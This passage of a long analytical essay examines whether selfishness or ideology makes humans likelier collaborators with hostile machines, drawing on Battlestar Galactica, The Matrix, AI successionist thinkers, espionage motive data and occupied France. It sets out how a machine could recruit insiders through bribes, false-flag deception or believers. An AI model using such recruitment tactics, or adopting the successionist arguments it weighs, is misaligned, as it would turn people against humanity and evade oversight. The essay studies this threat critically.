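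Lee Adama, the commander's son, has joined the defence. He argues that Baltar had no good choices when the Cylons arrived, that the fleet has forgiven many other people for serious offences, and that it wants to put its shame about New Caprica on one man. The judges acquit Baltar by three votes to two, with Lee's father in the majority.

Strange Horizons summarises the argument as being that Baltar did no worse than anyone else might have done, and calls this a contemptuous way to let him off. The argument is convincing for the surrender and fairly convincing for the signature. It wouldn't excuse the warhead, because most people would not give a nuclear weapon to an enemy agent they loved. It wouldn't excuse the affair either, unless most people in his job would have let a lover into the mainframe.

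The judges never consider the affair, because the prosecution can't prove what Baltar gave Six. The computers and almost everyone who worked with them are gone. In "33", a scientist called Amarak claims to have information about a traitor in the ministry, but the fleet shoots down his ship for fear that the Cylons are using it to track the fleet. The forged photograph in "Six Degrees of Separation", which shows Baltar carrying explosives into the mainframe, also helps him. When it turns out to be a fake, President Roslin publicly clears him, which makes the charge harder to believe if anyone repeats it later.

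Before the trial, Adama questioned Baltar under a hallucinogenic drug, and Baltar admitted, without giving details, that he had unwittingly helped the Cylons. Under the American rule, this wouldn't count as a confession in open court, and only Six could have witnessed most of what he did. New Caprica had thousands of witnesses, many of them angry. So the court tries Baltar for his public acts there, which he committed under pressure, and never hears about the help he had freely given the Cylons in private.

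Baltar tells Roslin the truth about the attack in the fourth season, when he is wounded and she has given him a painkiller. She leaves him to bleed to death, then changes her mind and saves him. This is the closest he comes to being judged for the attack, and Roslin had wanted him convicted all along. Hawkins (2018), in *Avishai Margalit. On Betrayal*, quotes Margalit's warning that an accusation of treason is "a big stick", which leaves little room for nuance. The fleet had accused Baltar of treason over his actions on New Caprica, for which he had his best excuses.

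### Two readings of Baltar

In his guide for the writers, Moore calls Baltar "in league with the enemy without being treasonous". He says Baltar has a conscience and regrets the harm he has done, but not enough to risk punishment. Denying that Baltar is treasonous is defensible when he has just lost his world, since he never meant to help the Cylons. But Moore wrote the guide before the episodes in which Baltar hides Sharon's test result and gives Gina the warhead. Moore also calls him "duplicitous without being untrustworthy", but few people who had trusted Baltar would agree.

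Loftis judges Baltar much more harshly, comparing him to the tyrannical man in Plato's *Republic*, whose soul is controlled by his lowest desires, with lust ruling the rest. Loftis cites the Plato scholar Julia Annas, who explains that lust makes a person pursue its object and disregard everything else he cares about. To satisfy his lust, the tyrannical man lies and steals, then betrays his parents, and if he has enough power he betrays his city. He lives in fear and has allies but no friends. If he becomes an actual ruler, he is even more wretched, because he has to flatter the people he depends on. Baltar tells Adama that as president he doesn't have to listen to anyone, but a year later he is taking orders from the Cylons.

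Lust explains the affair and the warhead, but Baltar accuses Doral, lies about Sharon's test and signs the death list out of fear. The two motives are connected because, as Loftis points out, every lie gives Baltar something new to fear. He gives Six access to the mainframe out of desire, then does further harm to keep that secret. This explains how a man who never intended to help the Cylons could go on helping them after he knew what he had done.

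The comparison with Plato's tyrant is less useful for judging whether Baltar is a traitor. Loftis writes that Baltar sold out the human race to Six, but doesn't consider what he knew at the time. Plato was judging souls, and a man can have a thoroughly disordered soul without committing treason. Loftis also concedes that Baltar's talent for survival doesn't fit Plato's tyrant, who seems too mad to last long.

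Loftis wrote before the fourth season, in which Baltar changes. *Plutarch and Augustine on the Battlestar Galactica* accepts the comparison with Plato's tyrant for most of the series but calls Baltar's decision in the finale his first genuinely altruistic deed. Given a chance to leave the *Galactica* before a rescue mission that will probably kill him, he stays to fight. That choice is plausible for Moore's Baltar, who has a conscience but usually lacks the courage to act on it, but harder to explain if he is Plato's tyrant.

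## Collaborators moved by power, peace or faith

Moore adapted his Baltar, who is cowardly but has a conscience, from a much simpler villain. In Glen A. Larson's original *Battlestar Galactica* (1978), Baltar knows who the Cylons are and helps them destroy the Twelve Colonies to gain power. Other characters in the two fictional worlds harm their own side because they believe in peace or in the life the machines offer, and Moore's Baltar ends up worshipping the Cylons' God.

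### The Baltar of 1978

The first Baltar, played by John Colicos, is a politician on the colonies' ruling council near the end of a thousand-year war. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Baltar (TOS)*, he has plotted for years to make himself dictator, with the Cylons as his "iron fist". The colonial president thanks him for arranging a peace treaty, but the treaty is a trap, and the Cylons attack while the colonists are expecting peace.

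Battlestar Galactica Wiki, a separate fan encyclopedia, describes a narrower bargain, in which the Cylons would spare Baltar's own colony so that he could rule it. In both accounts they cheat him. Once he has done his part, their ruler, the Imperious Leader, orders his execution. In the cinema version of the first episode, the Cylons behead him. In the television version, a new Imperious Leader spares him and gives him a warship, reasoning that it takes a human to hunt the human survivors. The producers kept Baltar alive because they wanted a recurring human villain for the weekly series, with more dramatic potential than the Cylons, so his survival is very weak evidence of how a conqueror would treat a collaborator.

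Like Cypher, the Baltar of 1978 has to do his part first and rely on a promise that nobody can enforce. Smith could easily have kept his promise to Cypher, but Baltar is asking the Cylons, who want every human dead, to spare some for him to govern.

He also has more to lose than Cypher. Suppose that ruling a colony is worth 12 to him and his present life of wealth and power is worth 9. By the rule that applied to Cypher, he should accept only if the chance that the Cylons will give him the colony is above three in four. Given what the Cylons want, that chance must be close to zero.

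A tie-in book, Bruce Kraus's *Encyclopedia Galactica* (1979), also gives him a grievance. In Battlestar Wiki's summary, he grows up on a mining asteroid. The Cylons capture it when he is 17 and hold him prisoner for five years, and he blames two other colonies for failing to honour a defence treaty. After his release he builds the largest fuel-trading company in the galaxy, gets bored and enters politics, where he wins support by telling people that the Cylons can be reasonable. This history helps explain why he would let the other colonies be destroyed, but it makes it even harder to see why he would trust the Cylons after they had imprisoned him.

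The Baltar of the 1978 series has no loyalty to the Cylons either. In "The Hand of God", while the humans hold him prisoner, he explains how to disable a Cylon warship's sensors in return for Commander Adama's promise to leave him on a habitable planet with supplies and a short-range transmitter.

Baltar could not have disarmed the colonies alone. The colonists who supported his treaty did so out of a sincere and decent hope that the war would end, and they unwittingly collaborated with the Cylons.

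### Why Moore changed him

Battlestar Wiki says Moore found the original Baltar's motive nonsensical, citing *So Say We All* (2018), an oral history of the franchise by Mark Altman and Edward Gross. It then quotes a speaker it doesn't name, presumably Moore, who objects that the Cylons meant to leave nobody alive, asks "who is he going to be dictator over?", and wonders why Baltar would want the job.

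The complaint is that the motive doesn't make sense as a person's reason. A sensible man who wanted power would not have taken this deal. Sparing one colony would give him somebody to rule, but the audience would have to believe he trusted the Cylons to spare it.

Moore's description of the new Baltar is better documented. In *Interview with Ronald D. Moore, December 17, 2002*, Cullen (2002) questioned him by email, a year before the miniseries aired and after casting notes had leaked. Cullen suggested that the character sounded like an innocent bystander. "Baltar is not a victim," Moore replied. He described a man who willingly breaks laws for personal gain, who gave Six access partly to advance his career, and who would sacrifice the people around him to survive.

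Moore, by contrast, told Cullen that "because they're EVIL" had never been a satisfying reason for the Cylons to chase a few thousand refugees across the galaxy, and that a threat lasting a whole series needed a deeper motivation. So he gave the Cylons a philosophy and a religion, and wrote Baltar, who let them in, as a man with an affair and a career.

The 1978 Baltar was already selfish. He had no ideology and wanted to be a dictator, which is as selfish as wanting a lover. Moore's version is therefore not evidence that Moore considered ideology and found selfishness more believable. Both Baltars are ambitious, and the main change is in what Baltar knows. The first understands that he is helping the Cylons destroy the colonies, while Moore's thinks he is helping a company win contracts.

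That change suggests that audiences weigh a character's motive against the harm he expects to cause. An affair is an adequate motive for leaking secrets to a contractor, but a poor one for knowingly killing several billion people. Moore could keep an ordinary motive and still have the catastrophe because his Baltar didn't see it coming. This is one writer's judgement, and it concerns only believability. Cypher shows that a knowing traitor can also convince an audience, but he has a miserable life to escape, and the machines could easily give him what he wants.

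### The peace movement

Some humans in the remake harm their own side out of conviction. In "Epiphanies", a movement that wants the government to make peace with the Cylons tampers with the fleet's ammunition and attacks a ship that refines its fuel.

The collaborators who want peace have a case with some merit. Fewer than 50,000 people are running from an enemy that has already killed billions. If humanity can't win, they argue, every battle only brings extinction closer, and a settlement may be its best hope. They conclude that someone has to make President Roslin and Adama stop fighting.

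The weak point is the idea that the Cylons would settle. They have already spent months hunting the fleet, and sabotage would weaken whatever reason they might have to negotiate, because they would have little need to bargain with people who can't shoot back. Caprica Six and another Cylon later persuade their people to stop trying to exterminate humanity, but they do so because of their own experiences among humans, and the result is the occupation of New Caprica.

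These saboteurs think peace would be better for humans. They don't need to think the Cylons are right or hope they win, so their motive isn't ideological in the sense defined earlier. They are still witting collaborators, because they know that a fleet short of fuel and working ammunition helps the Cylons.

An enemy can therefore benefit from a belief that neither supports nor opposes its cause, as Six benefited from Baltar's contempt for the old computer rules. The believers may not get what they wanted. People in this movement had demanded negotiations, but they ended up helping Gina, a Cylon, obtain a nuclear warhead from Baltar.

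The saboteurs are less memorable characters than Baltar, but this is a poor test of whether belief makes a convincing motive, because most of them appear in only part of one episode while he appears across four seasons.

### Baltar's conversion

Baltar begins the series as an atheist, which irritates the Six in his head. She tells him that God has a plan for him, and later that she is an angel. In the remake's episode "The Hand of God", the officers planning an attack on a Cylon fuel base ask him which building to bomb. He has no idea and points at one, which turns out to be the right one. He decides that God guided him.

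By the fourth season, Baltar leads a small, mostly female religious community aboard the *Galactica*. He makes illegal wireless broadcasts to the fleet, and his following grows. He calls himself a profoundly selfish man and preaches that God loves everyone despite their sins, because all people are perfect as they are.

Baltar had no religion when he gave Six access to the defence mainframe, and he thought the Cylons were badly designed. He came to worship their God, in whose name they destroyed the colonies, only later. Faith was therefore not his motive, though it might seem so to someone who didn't know the order of events.

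Baltar's faith does not make him a better servant of the Cylons either. The first time he acts on it, the fleet destroys a Cylon base. By the time he is preaching, the Cylons are fighting a civil war, and one side has allied with the humans.

The series allows that he may be right. Six knows things that Baltar could not, and in the finale he tells both sides that there is another presence among them. In *See You On the Other Side*, an interview about that episode, Moore says he didn't want to put "a bearded guy in the heavens" on screen and preferred to leave the divine mysterious. Even if Baltar's belief is true, he may hold it for a bad reason, because he has an obvious interest in believing in a God who considers him perfect.

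### The Cypherites

Cypher wants to go back into the Matrix and shows no interest in whether anyone else does. In *The Matrix Online*, a multiplayer game that ran from 2005 to 2009, a movement turns his wish into a doctrine. The game takes place after the third film, under a truce that lets Zion go on freeing people. Gizmodo describes the Cypherites as freed humans aligned with the machines, who want their knowledge erased so they can return to the Matrix. According to Rodriguez Torres in *Matrix 4 theory reveals the return of a mind-blowing forgotten villain*, they took their name from Cypher and carry out attacks to keep other people from waking up.

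One Cypherite leader repeats Cypher's crime almost exactly. *The Matrix Online Archives* (Ortiz, 2020), a compilation of game documents and fan summaries, describes a hovercraft crew member named Toorima who is secretly the Cypherite assassin Veil. Toorima plants a device on a crewmate's chair that kills him during a mission. The victim had been getting close to finding out who Veil was.

The movement's preacher is Cryptos, a street magician who wears a blue pill in a crystal around his neck. He tells passers-by that they can't dream if they are fully awake, and that they should return and submit to a higher authority. Matrix Resolutions, a fan site that recorded the story as it unfolded, reports that he publicly invited everyone who wished to "embrace the world as it should be".

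Cryptos also preaches about a man he calls "the giver of sleep", whom Matrix Resolutions takes to be Cypher, and says he thinks this man "would join us". That seems doubtful, because Cypher asked to forget everything, and he couldn't campaign for the right to forget if he remembered nothing. The Cypherites have to stay awake to fight, so they are putting off what they say they want. This is decent evidence that they believe in it for other people as well as for themselves.

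According to Ortiz, the Cypherites attack Zion's recruitment teams to stop them from waking people "against their will". Cypher similarly complained that Morpheus had tricked him. The complaint has some merit, because someone who has never heard of the Matrix can't give informed consent to leaving it. But the people in the pods never agreed to be there either. A movement that cared about consent would want to tell them the truth and let them choose, which would mean waking them up, at least briefly.

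A splinter group wants to put everyone back into the Matrix at once, and Veil declares it an enemy of all Cypherites. Her position is consistent, since forcing free people into the Matrix violates consent at least as badly as dragging sleepers out of it.

Rodriguez Torres adds that the machines controlled Cryptos and his followers all along. Cryptos had been an officer of Zion who wanted to destroy the Matrix along with every human still connected to it. Ortiz reproduces a recording in which an Agent worries that Cryptos is unstable, and Cryptos admits that he still has his old memories. The machines had apparently altered his mind, but incompletely. So the preacher is the only person in the movement whose belief can't count as his own.

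This serves the machines better than Cypher's deal did. They had to negotiate a reward with Cypher, and they got one attempt to capture one captain. A preacher can bring them dozens of volunteers who take the risks themselves. But this is a game plot, and the players who joined the Cypherites risked nothing worse than losing a fight, so it can't show that many people would volunteer in reality.

### People who would welcome a successor

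Some people outside fiction think that machines should eventually replace humanity, or that it would be no tragedy if they did. Critics often call them successionists. Holding this view or lecturing about it is not collaboration, because it doesn't give an attacker practical help, such as a password.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who worked on artificial brains, expects people to divide over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly more capable than any human. Cosmists want to build them, and Terrans want to stop them. The Cosmists argue that a human life is tiny and brief beside the universe, that creating godlike minds would be the greatest thing people could do, and that stopping at the human level would be a kind of cosmic failure.

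De Garis leans towards the Cosmists, although he accepts that artilects might exterminate humanity. He also gives the Terrans' reply that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's life. He forecasts that this dispute will lead to a war that kills billions. In his forecast, the Terrans strike first, before the artilects become too powerful to stop, so most of the deaths come from humans fighting each other over machines that may not exist yet.

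Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a calmer case. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. He gave the argument in steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
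2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. People can choose to see the new minds as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

The fourth step is open to question, since the cleverest people don't generally run countries, and the first would weaken if governments agreed on limits. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that we should welcome it. Patel objected that thinking of AIs as part of humanity is little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power. Sutton's comparison with children has the same limit, since parents can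 accept that they won't control their children's lives and still care a great deal about whether those children grow up to be murderers.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, tries to define which machines would deserve to take over. He describes a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would prefer that it, not humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and forms of experience. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco. He told *Wired* that his movement was not about destroying humanity, and that if anything he wanted AI progress to slow down so that it would go in the right direction.

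His position shows the gap between the belief and the act unusually clearly. On his view, an unconscious machine that wiped out humanity would be a disaster, because nothing of value would remain. Someone who agreed with him would therefore have strong reasons to refuse Agent Smith until Smith could show that the machines were worthy. But there is no accepted test for consciousness, so nobody could check a machine's claim to be conscious.

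Bernard Williams offers a more basic objection in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after he died in 2003. He imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thinks the only question left for someone who sides with them after hearing the arguments is "Which side are you on?" In his view, loyalty to human beings doesn't need a justification that would satisfy an impartial outsider.

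A successionist can reply that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Williams denies that the cases are alike. "He's a human being" does seem to be a reason to save someone, whereas "he's white" is not, and people who discriminate by race usually know that they need to invent a better one. This will not persuade someone who thinks a conscious machine's life matters just as much. But even that person can think that a successor would be better than humanity and also think it wrong to murder people to bring it about, just as you can expect your children to improve on you without wanting them to hasten your death.

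Sutton's argument gives a believer even less reason to act. If succession is coming whatever anyone does, it doesn't need an insider's help.

### Belief as a cause and as an excuse

Someone who helps an enemy and praises its cause may have helped for other reasons. A belief *causes* an act if the person would not have done it without the belief, and is only an *excuse* if the person would have acted anyway and adopted the belief to feel or look better.

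The Cypherites who attack recruitment teams are acting for a cause. Killing a rebel who wakes strangers doesn't bring the killer any closer to his own pod, so a private wish for the simulated life can't explain it. He has to think that sleepers in general are better off asleep. This applies only to the followers, since Cryptos's preaching is the result of what the machines have done to his mind.

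Baltar uses faith to excuse his betrayal, though he wasn't thinking of God when he gave Six the access she wanted. In "The Hub", a fourth-season episode, he lies wounded and drugged and tells Roslin about his part in the attack on the colonies. He compares himself to a flood that wipes out most of humanity and lets the rest begin again, and points out that nobody blames a flood. He says he used to blame himself, but his guilt disappeared when he realized that God made the man who made that choice, and that God made everyone perfect.

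Baltar has tried something similar before. While living among the Cylons in the third season, he begins to suspect that he is one of them, and admits that this is wishful thinking. If he were a Cylon, he would be a hero to his own people and have nothing to be forgiven for. The religious version is a more secure way to escape guilt because a blood test can't disprove it.

Cypher improvises an excuse of his own. At dinner he tells Smith that he knows the steak isn't real. Later, when Trinity tells him on the phone that the Matrix isn't real, he disagrees and says it can be more real than the world outside. He has learned nothing new about the Matrix between the two conversations, but he has shot two of his friends and is about to unplug more of them.

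Dates don't always settle the matter, because people can adopt an excuse while they are still doing what it excuses. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) that this may help the idea of succession spread. Building AI is uncomfortable for someone who thinks it could kill everyone. The theory that humanity's replacement is noble, or at least inevitable, eases that discomfort, so it can be popular whether or not it is true.

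Kulveit's argument doesn't refute Sutton or Faggella, since a comforting theory may still be correct. It also fits some successionists better than others. Faggella, for example, wants developers to slow down, so his views offer little comfort to one who wants to feel better about working faster.

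## Whether selfishness or ideology makes the likelier collaborator

A Cypherite who kills for a doctrine and a Cypher who kills for a life of steak dinners can both be believable in a story. It is harder to say which of them a machine would be more likely to find in the world. The case for the selfish one goes like this:

1. Many insiders want money, comfort, sex or admiration, and very few are devoted to a machine's cause.
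2. The machine needs only one insider with the right access.
3. Selfish wants are cheap to satisfy.
4. The insider need not know whom he serves.
5. So a machine that finds a human collaborator will probably have found a selfish one.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. That premise is plainly true of wants, but wanting money is very different from betraying someone to get it. Everybody on the *Nebuchadnezzar* presumably wanted better food, yet only Cypher betrayed the crew. The argument requires the stronger claim that selfish wants lead to more betrayals than ideological causes do. Nobody can count the people who have betrayed humanity to machines, so the nearest evidence comes from people who betrayed their own side to other people.

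### What moved American spies

Katherine Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted the motives of 209 Americans. Courts had convicted most of them of spying or a related crime, and there was clear evidence against the rest. Herbig wrote for a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Its staff compiled the cases from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, recorded each person's motives and, where there were several, chose a main one.

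| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| All spies | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. It covers communists, supporters of terrorist groups and people attached to a second homeland. "Ingratiation" means trying to win somebody's favour.

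Over the whole period, money was the main motive about twice as often as divided loyalties, but its lead varied. It was the main motive for 44 percent of the spies who began before 1980 and about 63 percent of those who began in the 1980s, when commentators worried about young Americans selling secrets for cash. Among those who began in 1990 or later, the two motives were almost equally common.

Herbig offers several reasons for the change, and some don't concern motive. Travel and the internet make it easier to maintain foreign ties, and more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Her study also covers more than classic spying, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and most of the foreign-agent cases without a classic spying charge are recent.

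Divided loyalties are also a poor match for the ideological motive. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal who had grown up in British Palestine, let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement. He told the judge that he thought he was helping Israel "without harming the United States", so he apparently had no wish for the United States to lose. Of the 30 recent spies in whom Herbig found any divided loyalty, 17 were naturalised citizens. Attachments like these often come from childhood and relatives, and humans have no such ties to the Cylons. If spies who acted for a homeland were left out, money would probably lead causes as a motive by much more than two to one, though Herbig's counts don't separate homelands from causes.

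Wanting money also differs somewhat from wanting comfort. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, needed to pay his debts, but he later explained that he cared less about what the money could buy than about what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." This is closer to Baltar's need for admiration than to Cypher's wish for comfort. Both motives are selfish, so the difference doesn't affect the comparison with ideology.

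The nearest category to Baltar's own motive is ingratiation, and as a main motive it is rare. Counting secondary motives as well, it rises from six people in the earliest group to 12 in the 1980s and 22 since 1990, or about a third of recent spies. The wish for recognition rises from two people to 18. (Disgruntlement, which is resentment at one's treatment, usually at work, is neither comfort, desire nor ideology, although Cypher has plenty of it.)

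The counts of main motives depend heavily on judgement. More than half of the 209 spies had several motives, including 45 of the 67 most recent, and Herbig admits that choosing the main one was subjective. Of the 25 recent spies whose main motive was judged to be money, 18 also had other motives. Among the 22 recent spies with a single motive, nine acted from divided loyalties and seven for money.

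For some spies, the only evidence of motive is what they said after their arrest. Herbig warns that spies then tend to describe themselves generously. Most people would rather have served a cause than taken a bribe, so these accounts probably make divided loyalties seem more common than they were. Baltar also describes himself generously when he tells Roslin that God made the man who betrayed the colonies. Evidence from the time of the crime, such as bank deposits or messages to a handler, is better when it exists.

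The spies nobody caught could distort the counts in the opposite direction. A paid spy has to receive the money and will probably spend some of it, so unexplained wealth can give him away. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn took no money in the three decades they spied for Cuba, so they had none to explain. As an invented example, if 200 people spied for money and 200 for a cause, and the authorities caught half of the first group and a quarter of the second, they would have caught 100 paid spies and 50 ideological ones. This is almost exactly Herbig's ratio, even though the two kinds of spy were equally common. The bias could also run the other way, since an official who admires the enemy may say so to a colleague who reports him.

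A count of spies also weights them equally, regardless of whether they succeeded. Many of the young servicemen who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s failed, but each counts as much as the Myerses.

There is fair evidence that selfish motives are at least as common as ideological ones among known spies, and probably more common than ideological motives not tied to a homeland. This isn't enough to establish the first premise, because Herbig's study covers only people who spied and can't show what fraction of indebted, vain or lonely officials would do the same.

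### One insider, bought cheaply or deceived

The second premise, that one insider is enough, depends on how the defenders organise themselves. It holds for the colonial fleet because nearly every ship ran Baltar's program. It would fail if several people had to approve any dangerous action.

Even where one collaborator is enough, selfishness has no special advantage, because a believer with the right password is as useful to the machines as a selfish person with the same password. If anything, the large number of selfish people matters less in that case, since a machine that already has one collaborator may gain little from a second.

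The evidence better supports the third premise, that selfish wants are cheap to satisfy. Herbig's study gives the payments for 172 of the spies. Ninety-four received nothing, though the authorities had intercepted about half of these before they could hand anything over. Of the 78 who received money, 60 got less than $100,000, and only four got $1 million or more. These sums are small for a government and might be even smaller, relative to its means, for a machine that could run businesses or steal.

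But those spies were selling secrets to a foreign government, and most of them presumably expected to go on living in much the same country afterwards. Their prices are poor evidence of what anyone would demand for helping to destroy it. Satisfying desire can also take time and effort, as Six finds over almost two years. And because selfish wants are modest, the defenders can satisfy them too. Better food and a captain who listened might have kept Cypher loyal, but no pay rise would have changed a Cypherite's mind.

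The fourth premise has good real examples. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was hoping to retire into a well-paid consulting job when he met Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. Bergersen gave him secret information, believing it was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail, and Kuo tucking a bundle of cash into his shirt pocket.

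Like Baltar, Bergersen knew he was committing a crime and was wrong about who benefited. Spies call this a false flag, meaning the recruiter pretends to work for somebody the target would rather help. Herbig lists money as Bergersen's main motive, followed by a wish to please Kuo and hopes for his own career. He would have had the same selfish reasons if he had known he was helping China, but he might have thought the risk or harm too great.

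A false flag also works on believers. A recruiter can pose as an agent of whatever cause the target already believes in, as the Cylons of 1978 did when they used the colonists' hopes for peace. Two other people in Herbig's study, Frederick Hamilton and Lawrence Franklin, thought that sharing secrets might help prevent a war. A machine that can lie about who it is therefore isn't limited to people devoted to machines. It can also approach pacifists, patriots and the devout, so many more believers could be useful to it than the first premise suggests. Like the saboteurs in the fleet's peace movement, these people would be neither selfish nor on the machine's side.

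### What a selfish person would lose

One objection is that a selfish person needs human society to enjoy what he has. If machines destroy or enslave humanity, he loses his money and anywhere to spend it, as well as his lovers and admirers. The more he cares about himself, the more reason he has to refuse. On this view, selfishness explains why people sell secrets to rival governments but hardly explains why anyone would knowingly help to end the world.

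Both stories need a special arrangement to get around this. Cypher believes he is exempt from the ruin because the machines will put him back inside the Matrix, where Zion's destruction can't harm him. Baltar has no such exemption, but Six deceives him about what he is risking. Neither betrayal would make sense otherwise. Cypher would hardly hand over Morpheus for a steak if he expected to die with Zion, and Baltar would have refused if Six had truthfully offered him two years of her company followed by a nuclear war. The Baltar of 1978 does rely on an exemption, though apparently Moore didn't find it convincing.

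The first four premises therefore omit that a selfish collaborator usually has to be either exempt from the harm, with somewhere safe to go, or deceived about the danger. An exemption depends on the machine keeping a promise that nobody can enforce. Deception doesn't require the insider to trust the machine, because he doesn't know a machine is involved, but it fails if he makes the telephone call that Baltar never made.

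There are circumstances in which selfishness could work with neither. One is that the insider's part is small. Let *b* be what the reward is worth to him and *L* what he would lose if humanity fell. Let *d* be the amount by which his help raises the chance of that happening. Looking only at his own interests, he should help when

*b* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose the reward is worth 1 to him and everything he would lose is worth 1,000. If his help raises the chance of ruin by one in 100, his expected loss is 10, and he should refuse. If it raises the chance by only one in 10,000, his expected loss is 0.1, and he should accept.

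Suppose 5,000 people receive the same offer and all accept. If their effects add up, they raise the chance of ruin by a half, and each faces an average loss of 500 for a reward of 1. Nobody has lied to them, and none of them has anywhere safe to go. Each has reasoned correctly about his own share, like a driver who knows that his one car will not change the climate.

This answers part of the objection, but it conflicts with the second premise. If the machine needs only one insider, that insider's help isn't small. Baltar's access alone came close to deciding the war, so *d* was large for him, and a selfish Baltar who knew the facts should have refused any offer. Selfish people who know the facts are much more useful to a machine that needs thousands of them to rent it buildings and ignore odd invoices than to one that needs a single password.

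Another possibility is that the insider has little to lose. Cypher's misery makes his *L* small even before Smith offers him anything. *L* could also be small for a dying man or someone who doesn't think far ahead. Herbig notes that in espionage, as in fraud, the consequences tend to seem distant and abstract, while the benefits are immediate. But *L* includes everyone the insider loves. Plenty of people who take bribes spend the money on their children, and such a man has a great deal to lose even after his own death. So ordinary greed isn't enough, because the insider would also have to care about almost nobody.

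He might also believe that the machines will win anyway, which makes *d* zero. Any reward is then worth taking, even if he expects to die with everyone else. But the machine may have lied to him about its chances.

### What the believer offers

Someone who thinks the machines ought to win is the obvious candidate to help them knowingly, even if he expects to die as a result. The machines don't need to promise him anything or lie about whom he is helping.

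The believer may also recruit himself, which saves the machine from approaching people who could refuse and call the police. Greedy people volunteer too, though, which reduces this advantage. About 60 percent of the spies in Herbig's most recent group were volunteers, and the most common way to begin was to contact a foreign embassy. A greedy volunteer needs to know that there is a buyer. If the machine is hiding its intentions he won't know, but a believer won't know that there is anything to join either.

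The defenders can't outbid the machines for an ideological collaborator. Of the 94 spies in the study who received no payment, 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for any. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, told the court that she had "felt morally obligated" to help the island defend itself, so a bonus from her employer would not have stopped her.

A believer can lose his faith, a risk that doesn't arise with someone who collaborates for money. Someone who hopes that machines will be wiser than people may change his mind when he sees what they do. Caprica Six starts the war as a pious servant of the Cylon God and comes to regret her part in it. The believer most useful to the machines would want them to win however badly they behaved. Such people must be rarer than those who like the idea of a machine successor, most of whom would presumably balk at a massacre.

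Ideology is also easier to notice than greed. A person who publishes essays in favour of replacing humanity may have trouble getting a job protecting it, whereas an engineer who wants a bigger house is unlikely to raise suspicion.

### Occupied France

The spies Herbig studied mostly worked alone and in peacetime. German-occupied France (1940–1944) is a better guide to collaboration with an enemy that has already won the first battle and needs a lot of local help.

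In 1968, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished between collaboration out of interest and collaboration out of conviction. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, *state collaboration* came from necessity and aimed to keep order and the economy going, which suited both sides, while *collaborationism* came from individual conviction. *Wartime collaboration*, another encyclopedia article, also credits Hoffmann with the terms *servile* collaboration, which means serving an enemy for personal survival or comfort, and *ideological* collaboration, which means arguing for working with the enemy.

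Only the servile kind matches the comfort motive. An official who kept the trains running so that people could eat may have had no selfish motive, so not everyone who collaborated without conviction should be counted as selfish. Hoffmann himself didn't put much weight on the categories. History News Network quotes him as saying there were "almost as many collaborationisms as there were proponents or practitioners of collaboration." Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940–1944*, also finds that state collaboration and collaborationism influenced each other, so the line between them was not clear-cut. According to EHNE, many of the most extreme collaborators felt they were acting as patriots.

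With those cautions, the history supports the first premise fairly well. EHNE describes collaboration as fundamental to the way occupied Europe worked, and explicit commitment to the Nazi cause as marginal by comparison. Berlin cared more about supplies and security than about doctrine, so it had little interest in promoting extremists as long as the politicians, officials and businessmen who already ran things would cooperate. A machine looking for access would have the same reason to prefer a compliant engineer to a devoted follower who couldn't provide it.

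The later part of the occupation suggests that believers make the likelier collaborators. While Germany was winning, more people had helped out of self-interest than out of conviction. After the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Germany demanded more food, workers and soldiers, and resistance grew. People who had cooperated out of necessity gradually withdrew their support or did less, while those who stayed did so out of conviction. In France, convinced collaborators began to enter the government at the end of 1943, when a careful opportunist would have been distancing himself from the Germans.

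The risk that a selfish collaborator will desert matters more the longer a machine needs help. The Cylons needed Baltar only until the bombs fell, so it made no difference that he would have deserted them as soon as he understood what he was helping them do. A machine that expected a long struggle would risk losing every helper who was waiting to see which side won.

### The soldiers of Verdun

In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) tried to measure one cause of French collaboration. They asked whether communities whose men had served under Marshal Pétain in 1916 were more likely to follow him in 1940, when many French people revered him as a hero of the First World War.

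The French army had recruited most of its infantry regiments locally, and it rotated them through the battle of Verdun, where Pétain commanded from late February until 1 May. Whether a regiment arrived before or after he left depended on military needs and had no obvious connection to the politics of its home towns. Towns in both groups had voted in much the same way in 1914. The researchers could therefore treat the rotation as roughly random, and they compared the towns using a list of 95,314 collaborators from the end of the Second World War.

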